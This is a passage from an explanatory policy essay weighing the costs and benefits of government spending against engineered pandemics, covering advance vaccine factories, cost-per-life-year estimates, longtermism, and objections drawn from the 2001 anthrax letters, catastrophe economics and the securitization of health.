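Low-cost precautions need far less from the forecasts. A program costing $50 million a year pays for itself if it saves about seven American lives a year on average, at $7 million each. For a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people, it breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance by 1 in 26 million:

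$50 million ÷ ($7 million × 183 million deaths) ≈ 1 in 26 million

On Ord's estimate, the yearly risk is about 1 in 3,300, so the precaution would have to remove slightly more than 0.01 percent of that risk to justify its cost. If there is a 1 percent chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2100, it would have to remove about 1/600 of the risk. Even a skeptic who expects engineered pandemics to kill an average of 340 Americans a year should accept a precaution that prevents 2 percent of those deaths.

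Someone who thinks catastrophe is a thousand times less likely than Ord does could still support such a program. The $5 million a year that a House bill would authorize for testing DNA-screening systems would be justified even if it saved less than one life a year. These calculations leave out the costs a rule imposes on laboratories and companies, which can be much larger than the government's own. If a badly drafted limit on research delayed a tuberculosis drug, the harm could easily exceed seven lives.

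### Vaccine factories built in advance

The most careful study of a single large investment is *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023), which estimates the value of having vaccine factories ready before a pandemic. They note that the world took roughly two years after detecting COVID-19 to produce enough vaccine for 70 percent of humanity. Scientists had effective vaccines within the first year, so most of that time went on expanding production.

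Glennerster and colleagues estimate that the chance of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 is about 1 percent a year. Researchers have documented 476 significant epidemics since 1600, and 271 of these have usable records of deaths and duration. Glennerster and colleagues use the older cases to estimate the ratio of large epidemics to small ones. They use the past 20 years to estimate how often epidemics now occur, which accounts for antibiotics and better hospitals.

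The estimate converts deaths into money using a worldwide value of a statistical life of $1.3 million, which is low because poorer people can pay less for safety. It also includes lost economic output and the future earnings that children lose when schools close. By this estimate, pandemics cost the world an average of $712 billion a year, and deaths account for 73 percent of that.

The proposed program would spend $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterward to keep capacity for 24 billion vaccine courses a year. That is three courses for each of the world's 8 billion people, because governments would have to start production before knowing which vaccines worked. The model assumes that only 30 percent of the capacity would be set up for a successful vaccine. Factories could switch another 40 percent to one after some months, and the rest would be useless in that pandemic.

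Glennerster and colleagues compare the program with a world that also rushes to make vaccines but begins building factories only when a pandemic arrives. Building capacity in advance would meet the 70 percent target about seven months sooner. Up to and including the next major pandemic, it would add $539 billion in benefits and $35 billion in costs, for a net gain of $504 billion. Costs stay low partly because the researchers assume that companies would rent the factories between pandemics to make other vaccines, recovering 70 percent of the expense.

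The gain remains above $280 billion when any one of the main assumptions is changed within a plausible range, including halving the frequency of pandemics or raising the discount rate from 4 to 6 percent. Pandemics would have to be 20 times rarer for waiting to be the better choice. The program would also be better than waiting if vaccines could prevent only slightly more than 3 percent of the remaining harm, compared with half in the main estimate.

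The study's estimates almost entirely exclude catastrophic engineered pandemics. They are based on records of natural disease, and the main estimate caps severity at the highest credible figure for the 1918 influenza, which killed about 5 percent of humanity over three years. Removing the cap more than doubles the expected losses from all pandemics, to almost $1.5 trillion a year, and raises the program's gain to nearly $1.3 trillion. Glennerster and colleagues leave the uncapped figures out of their main result because they depend on extending a statistical pattern well beyond anything on record.

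The model gives an 80 percent chance that at least one type of vaccine succeeds, which may be too high for a pathogen engineered to defeat vaccines. The 3 percent figure suggests that the program would still be worth its cost at a much lower success rate. Mismanagement is a more familiar risk. During COVID-19, contamination prevented the American company Emergent BioSolutions from delivering on its contracts for reserve production, so a government would need to keep checking that its factories worked.

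A single country would gain from acting alone. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain a net $61 billion, or $183 per person, from a program proportional to the global one. If the cost were divided by population, the American share would be roughly $2.5 billion at the start and $200 million a year. The $61 billion is probably far too low by American standards, because the calculation uses the same average loss per person from deaths for every country, based on a value of $1.3 million per statistical life. American agencies use a value about ten times as high.

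Companies will not build this capacity on their own. COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while in early 2021 the capacity to make one more course a year was worth about $5,800 to society. Manufacturers also earned little extra for delivering early. Some factories that made mRNA vaccines during the pandemic were already closing or converting to other products when the study appeared.

### The cost of saving a year of life

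Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a different measure. They ask how much it would cost to save one year of life, which makes biosecurity comparable with medicine. They extend the World Bank's estimate for better health systems to a century of protection at $250 billion, and calculate:

cost per life-year = C ÷ (N × L × R)

C is the cost, N the number of events expected in the century, L the life-years lost in each, and R the share of the harm the spending prevents. They set R at 20 percent for ordinary attacks but only 1 percent for extinction, because anyone trying to end humanity would probably design a pathogen to defeat medicine.

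The spending is poor value against small attacks, at $25 million or more per life-year saved if there are a hundred attacks that each kill up to ten people and each death loses 50 years of life. For extinction, Millett and Snyder-Beattie count everyone who would otherwise have lived. If humanity would otherwise have kept a population of 10 billion for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* survived, extinction would lose roughly 10^16 life-years. They apply this figure to their three estimates of the risk, then discount future years at 5 percent to represent a government that cares mainly about people alive now.

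| Basis for the risk of extinction | Cost per life-year, future generations counted | Cost per life-year, discounted at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Survey at the 2008 Oxford conference | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Accidents and misuse in pathogen research | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Death tolls of past terrorism and war | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

Rich countries generally consider a treatment worth buying if it costs less than $100,000 per year of healthy life. If future generations count, every cost estimate is well below that threshold. After discounting, only the survey-based estimate stays below it, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie distrust the survey. They calculate that the spending is worthwhile for people alive today if the yearly risk of extinction is above about 1 in 10,000. Ord's estimate is three times that, the tournament's biorisk experts'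 estimate is just above it, and the superforecasters' estimate is roughly one-eightieth of it.

Their table leaves out natural pandemics, although better health systems would help most against those. Adding one pandemic like COVID-19 per century, with 22 million deaths worldwide and an average of ten years lost per death, brings the cost to about $5,700 per life-year before discounting. That is a better return than either of their data-based estimates gives after discounting, and it does not involve extinction. It supports the conclusion in Shulman and Thornley's footnote that the strongest case for general preparedness comes from pandemics of a kind that has already happened.

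### Whose lives to count

Shulman and Thornley count only American lives. A 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the chance of 5 billion deaths would save 5 million people worldwide on average. Valued at $1.3 million each and discounted as before, those lives are worth about $3.3 trillion, five times the benefit to Americans alone. The 2023 guidance that Trump revoked had explained when agencies could consider effects abroad. Counting foreign lives would justify more expensive measures if countries shared the cost. For example, a $1 trillion program that reduced the risk by the same amount would fail the cautious American test but be worthwhile for a group of nations.

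Counting future generations raises the estimated benefits much further. Longtermism is the view that making the distant future go well should be a major moral priority, because so many people may live in it. Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermists and address the second half of their chapter to them, but they leave longtermism out of their calculation. About 80 percent of the life-years their package would save belong to Americans already alive. Those years alone are worth $517 billion, more than the package costs.

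Shulman and Thornley give two reasons why governments should not base their spending on the value of all future lives. Many people do not think it a great moral loss if future people never exist, and the argument would justify extreme policies. With 1.6 × 10^16 future life-years at stake, each valued at $100,000, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth $1.6 trillion. A government that followed this logic would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to fund tiny reductions in risk. It might also pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technology, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would remove such a government, and Shulman and Thornley think they would be right to object.

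Shulman and Thornley leave a small role for longtermism, or concern for the distant future. Cost-benefit analysis can include what people would pay to act on their moral beliefs. The Justice Department, for example, has considered how much people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. The same approach could justify refuges where a few survivors could rebuild after a catastrophe. Refuges would save too few people alive today to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but if Americans cared enough about the distant future to pay $5 a year each, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them. In a survey the paper cites, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone, rose from 23 to 50 percent when researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences.

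Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists would lose little by accepting this compromise, because the measures that most reduce the risk of extinction already pass the ordinary cost-benefit test. DNA screening and a larger treaty office clearly pass. The largest sewage-sequencing network is a much less certain case, because it passes on Ord's estimate but would have trouble passing on the superforecasters'. Whether the government should pay for it may depend on how much weight voters give to people not yet born.

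## Arguments against making it a top priority

Critics of a large effort against engineered pandemics argue that even if it passes a cost-benefit test, it may not deserve top priority, because other uses of the money may pass by a wider margin. They also doubt that the spending would work and fear that some of it would do harm. These objections hold even if the forecasts are right, and they are stronger if the forecasts overstate the probability.

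### The same money could save more lives elsewhere

Charities that hand out mosquito nets and malaria drugs in Africa save a child's life for roughly $5,000. Researchers have tested both measures in randomized trials, and malaria kills children there every year. Nobody can offer comparable evidence for a defense against a catastrophic engineered pandemic, because one has never occurred.

The superforecasters' answers in the 2022 tournament imply that engineered pandemics will kill an average of about 115,000 people a year worldwide, counting both the 1 percent and 10 percent thresholds. At $5,000 a life, spending $1 billion a year on malaria would save 200,000 people a year, more than a biodefense program with the same budget could save even if it removed the danger completely. The biorisk experts' answers imply about 380,000 deaths a year, so the program would have to remove more than half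 of the danger to match the malaria spending.

Comparing low-cost precautions with spending on malaria is also a stricter test than the one American agencies apply. Spending $50 million a year on malaria could save 10,000 lives. To match that, a precaution with the same cost would have to remove about 9 percent of the risk on the superforecasters' figures, or 3 percent on the experts'.

Drug-resistant infections compete with engineered pandemics for the same laboratories and budgets. In 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, Gregory Lewis cites a worst-case model in which drug-resistant infections kill 100 million people over 35 years, nearly 3 million a year. Lewis does not count them among the catastrophic risks, reasoning that they could not threaten humanity's future because people lived without antibiotics for most of history. But a health minister who cares mainly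 about preventing deaths has no reason to exclude them on that basis.

The comparison's weakness is that governments do not move money this way. With the American foreign aid agency gone, a dollar cut from pathogen detection would probably go to another domestic program or to the deficit, and domestic lives cost far more to save. The $5,000 cost of saving a life would also rise long before spending reached hundreds of billions of dollars, because charities would run out of unprotected children. General preparedness may compare well even with good alternatives. Lewis cites a World Bank estimate that better human and animal health systems would return 14 to 49 percent a year. Lewis thinks that figure is optimistic but doubts that the error is large enough to account for the whole advantage.

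Opportunity cost is a strong objection for an aid ministry or a donor who can spend anywhere and counts every life equally, but for a national treasury it is mostly a reason to limit the size of the program.

### Nobody can show that the spending would work

Shulman and Thornley's case for their package depends on a judgement that it would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Lewis similarly calls Millett and Snyder-Beattie's method a "black-box" calculation that assumes a given sum buys a given reduction in risk. Experience could not correct either guess, because no government would last long enough to observe the effect. If a program halved the yearly chance of a pandemic from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, the average wait for one would lengthen from 1,000 years to 2,000.

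Past government programs give some reason to doubt that spending on this risk is effective. In 2004 Project BioShield awarded its first large contract, $877 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, to VaxGen, a small company. The health department cancelled the contract two years later without receiving a dose. By 2014, BioWatch's air samplers had raised more than a hundred alarms, all caused by naturally occurring microbes rather than attacks. Both programs targeted a short list of known agents, and an engineered pathogen may not be on any such list.

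Some of the purchases were useful. The government had paid for a safer smallpox vaccine to defend against an attack, and in 2022 doctors used it against mpox, a related disease. Operation Warp Speed showed that money can speed up vaccines when the target is known. Officials can also measure the steps that lead to protection, even if they cannot measure the protection itself. For example, they can put a harmless marker in sewage and time how long a monitoring network takes to detect it, or check how many days a factory needs to switch to a new vaccine.

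A government could release money in stages as a program meets such targets, but companies could rely on staged money less than on a long-term fund like BioShield's. The objection is still strong against committing $300 billion to a package whose parts nobody has tested. It is much weaker against Grimm's airport network, where failure would cost $100 million a year.

### Defensive research can add to the danger

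The deadliest biological attack in modern American history probably began in the country's own defense laboratories. In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores in at least five envelopes. Two, postmarked a week after the September 11 attacks, went to the television presenter Tom Brokaw and the New York Post, and two postmarked October 9 went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Another, never found, apparently reached a tabloid publisher in Florida. The notes inside read like the work of Islamist terrorists.

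The 2001 anthrax letters made 22 people ill and killed five of them: a photo editor, two postal workers, a hospital employee and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. About 10,000 others took antibiotics as a precaution, and one mail center in Washington stayed shut for more than two years.

The FBI spent the early years of its investigation into the 2001 anthrax letters pursuing Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher whom it later cleared. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) instead names Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, who had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years. Investigators traced the spores to a flask that Ivins kept there. They found that he had worked unusually long hours alone in the laboratory at night just before each mailing and could not explain why, and that post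 offices near his home had sold envelopes from the same batch as those used in the mailings.

Investigators proposed a partly professional motive. Ivins's vaccine program was close to failing, and after the attacks it was "suddenly rejuvenated." Ivins died by suicide in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to seek an indictment, so no jury heard the evidence. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone.

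The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI had requested, found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with Ivins's flask but did not prove the link, because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. The review panel also wanted a fuller review of inconsistent traces of the strain at an overseas site where a terrorist group was said to have had an anthrax program. It did not examine the police evidence and took no view on anyone's guilt.

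These doubts are more about who mailed the spores than about what kind of place they came from. Scientists isolated the strain from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and sent it to the Army's institute, which later shared it with laboratories around the world. Nobody has recorded a natural outbreak of it since, so the mailed spores almost certainly descended from a research collection.

The attack led to more laboratories handling dangerous microbes. The Government Accountability Office counted five American laboratories of the highest containment level before 2001 and fifteen by 2007, including some not yet open. It also found that no federal agency tracked all the country's high-containment laboratories. About fifty laboratories of the highest level were operating worldwide by 2023. In 2015 the Army discovered that staff at one of its sites in Utah had for years been shipping live anthrax to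 other laboratories, thinking it was dead.

If a biodefense boom expanded research on potential pandemic pathogens by a tenth, the risk of a pandemic from that research might grow in proportion. In that case, a rough calculation using Millett and Snyder-Beattie's range for the risk and Gryphon Scientific's range for the deaths gives an increase of between 64 and 64,000 expected deaths a year. The top of that range is more than half the toll that superforecasters expect from engineered pandemics of every origin.

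Secrecy is also dangerous because a rival may mistake a secret defensive project for a weapons program and start one of its own. Founders Pledge therefore advises donors to prefer work that outsiders can recognize as defensive and that would be hard to misuse.

The best reply from defenders of biodefense is that most of the proposed defenses, such as respirators, air filters, sewage sequencing and DNA screening, involve no dangerous research. They can also point out that federal rules now require background checks on people who handle the most dangerous microbes, and that anthrax does not spread from person to person, though the same insider could have done far more damage with a contagious virus. The anthrax letters are a strong argument against creating new strains to study the threat and against increasing the number of places that store old ones.

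### Ordinary preparedness may be enough

Public health officials could argue that they need no special program for engineered pandemics, because a new virus calls for the same tests, vaccines and hospital beds whatever its origin. General progress has already greatly reduced the danger. In a simulation Lewis cites, the 1918 influenza striking today would still kill tens of millions, but a much smaller share of humanity, because each infected person's risk of death would be about 90 percent lower.

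GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the most effective uses of charitable money, guessed in an early review drawing on 2013 interviews that natural pandemics were the largest current biological threat, though it expected new biotechnology to become a greater one later. Even Founders Pledge, which regards engineered pathogens as the worst danger, favors measures that work against both natural and engineered pandemics.

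One answer is that ordinary preparedness failed against COVID-19. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first among 195 countries for preparedness, and the disease then killed more than a million Americans. Stronger preparedness might have worked better, but a country cannot assume that its current preparedness will cope with a worse pandemic. Preparedness also does little to prevent misuse, and Lewis argues that most existing work ignores the ways the worst disasters are likely to begin.

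For vaccines, tests and surveillance, though, the officials are largely right. A separate set of factories for engineered viruses would be wasteful. Only a few measures need their own advocate, mainly those that prevent misuse or protect essential workers in an outbreak too large for hospitals to handle. Few of these measures cost billions of dollars a year.

### Other catastrophes have a claim on the same income

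Cost-benefit analysis usually judges each project alone. Martin and Pindyck (2015) prove in *Averting Catastrophes* that this can go wrong when the dangers are very large. Suppose two disasters are certain to strike in the future unless a country pays to stop them. Each would halve consumption (what people have to live on), and averting either one costs 35 percent of consumption, now and later.

Losses hurt more as people get poorer. In the example, welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption, so a number closer to zero is better:

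| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

If averting each of two disasters costs 35 percent of consumption, and people would give up as much as 40 percent to avert one, each project is worthwhile on its own. But the best choice is to avert one disaster and accept the other. Paying for the first project leaves people poorer, and averting the second disaster is then worth only 33 percent of what they have left, which is less than it costs.

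Many small projects together can create the same problem. In another example, averting each of many minor catastrophes costs 1.5 percent of consumption and brings a benefit worth 2 percent. A country should avert only about 17 of them, or 6 if its people are much more averse to risk.

Martin and Pindyck also apply their method to seven real dangers, using numbers they call speculative. With moderate aversion to risk, society should avert five of them, including a "mega-virus" and bioterrorism, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With high aversion, it should still avert the virus, but it should avert a climate catastrophe instead of bioterrorism, even though averting bioterrorism would still be worth more than it costs. They assume that a bioterrorist attack would kill few people and do its damage mainly through panic and lost trade, so an engineered pandemic resembles their virus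 more than their bioterrorism.

Martin and Pindyck acknowledge that the usual rule still works when projects are few and small relative to the economy. The American biological package would cost about $30 billion a year, around a tenth of 1 percent of national output, and would remove only part of the risk. Martin and Pindyck's result also gives a reason to act, because averting one disaster is worth more when others remain unsolved. In their two-disaster example, people would pay 33 percent to avert a disaster if it were the only one and 40 percent if another was coming too.

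Martin and Pindyck's argument is therefore weak against any single biodefense program. It is much stronger against a movement that asks for large sums to address pandemics, nuclear war, AI and climate change, and justifies each request with a separate favorable calculation. Ranking pandemics first requires comparing all of these risks, and the tournament's forecasters did not rank them first.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses can justify almost anything

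Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, produced the most extreme version of the case for spending. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls it the dismal theorem. It has three steps:

1. People can only estimate how widely outcomes vary, from limited experience. Allowing for that ignorance produces a "fat tail", in which outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get worse.
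2. In the standard model of welfare, an extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing.
3. As disasters get worse, that value grows faster than their probability shrinks, so the expected benefit of protection is infinite.

To get a usable number, Weitzman sets a floor under how bad things can get. The floor depends on the value that a society places on its own survival, which can be written as L times a year's consumption. If p is the probability of a catastrophe that ends civilization, the most that society would pay to remove it is, in Weitzman's main example:

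share of consumption = pL ÷ (1 + pL)

With a probability of 0.5 percent and L equal to 1,000, the answer is 83 percent of all consumption. The next table applies the formula to the tournament's estimates of the probability that an engineered pathogen will leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. It crudely treats the whole period as a single moment.

| Probability | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
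| Biorisk experts, 1 percent | 50% | 91% |
| Superforecasters, 0.01 percent | 1% | 9% |

One formula for the share of consumption a country should give up to eliminate the risk of a catastrophic engineered pandemic gives answers from 1 to 91 percent, depending on two numbers that nobody knows. An official could use it to defend nearly any budget.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, disputes the theorem's infinite value. If having nothing were infinitely bad, people should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it will hit, but real societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them would also be ruinously expensive. The theorem also does not model policy. If no program could prevent the worst outcomes, they should not affect the choice between programs. Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*,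 shows that the value becomes finite if the benefit of an extra dollar has an upper limit.

Weitzman had anticipated much of this. Capping the loss removes the infinity, but the table shows how much the answer then depends on where the analyst sets the cap. Weitzman also worried that the theorem would "freeze all progress if taken too literally", and noted that half a dozen other dangers, including pandemics and biotechnology, might qualify. If the expected loss from each is infinite, the theorem gives no way to rank them.

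Weitzman thought a biotechnology disaster was much less likely than a climate disaster because nature has already tried countless genetic combinations and kept only the fittest. He was writing about genetically modified crops escaping into the wild, and his reasoning does not apply to a pathogen designed to do harm.

The critics have the stronger argument, so the dismal theorem is a poor basis for a budget. Their objections do not apply to calculations that put a finite value on each life, such as Shulman and Thornley's domestic test or the break-even figures for cheap precautions.

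### Treating disease as a security threat can backfire

Health officials who present disease as a security matter may win more money, but security priorities can pull health workers away from diseases that are already spreading. In December 2002 President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about 500,000 American health workers against smallpox, partly for fear that Iraq had the virus, though no one found it there. Fewer than 40,000 volunteered, and health departments complained that the campaign took staff away from their ordinary work.

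The loss of trust can be worse. In 2011 the CIA used a hepatitis vaccination drive in Pakistan as cover while it searched for Osama bin Laden. This gave militants who already called vaccination a foreign plot a real example to cite. They banned polio vaccinators from areas they controlled, and gunmen killed dozens of vaccinators and guards. Polio cases in Pakistan rose from 58 in 2012 to 306 in 2014. War and older suspicions also contributed, but the White House was concerned enough about the damage to promise that the CIA would not use vaccination programs again.

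Distrust can also stop countries from sharing information about a new disease. In 2007 Indonesia withheld bird flu samples from the World Health Organization because foreign companies would turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Its health minister later suggested that the United States might use such samples to make weapons. In a pandemic, a similar delay would hold up every vaccine that needed the virus's genetic sequence.

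Security agencies must do some of the work, because health ministries cannot track foreign weapons programs or investigate an attack. The practical answer is for civilian health agencies to run vaccination, disease surveillance and sample sharing without the involvement of intelligence agencies. Keeping these roles separate is also a reason not to move civilian research money into military programs unless the results stay open.

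### Which objections count against acting at all

To argue that engineered pandemics should not be the top priority, a critic only has to show that the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Arguing that a government should do nothing about them is much harder, because the critic would have to show that every available measure is useless or harmful.

The arguments about opportunity cost, unproven effects, overlap with ordinary preparedness and competition from other catastrophes concern how high engineered pandemics should rank and how much governments should spend on them. Together they make a strong case, on present evidence, against ranking engineered pandemics first and against buying the whole $300 billion package at once. The dismal theorem's failure removes a reason for unlimited spending, but the ordinary reasons for limited spending remain.

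Only two of the objections imply that a measure could be worse than doing nothing. Defensive research can release or supply the microbe it was meant to guard against, and security agencies can destroy the trust that vaccination depends on. Both objections apply to particular activities, such as creating more dangerous strains, running secret projects or using health workers as cover, which a government can avoid while taking other measures.

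Neither argument applies to testing DNA-screening systems, for which the House bill would authorize $5 million a year. Even to match malaria charities that save a life for $5,000, the testing would have to remove only about 1 percent of the risk that superforecasters estimate. This comparison leaves out the cost of screening to suppliers and laboratories.
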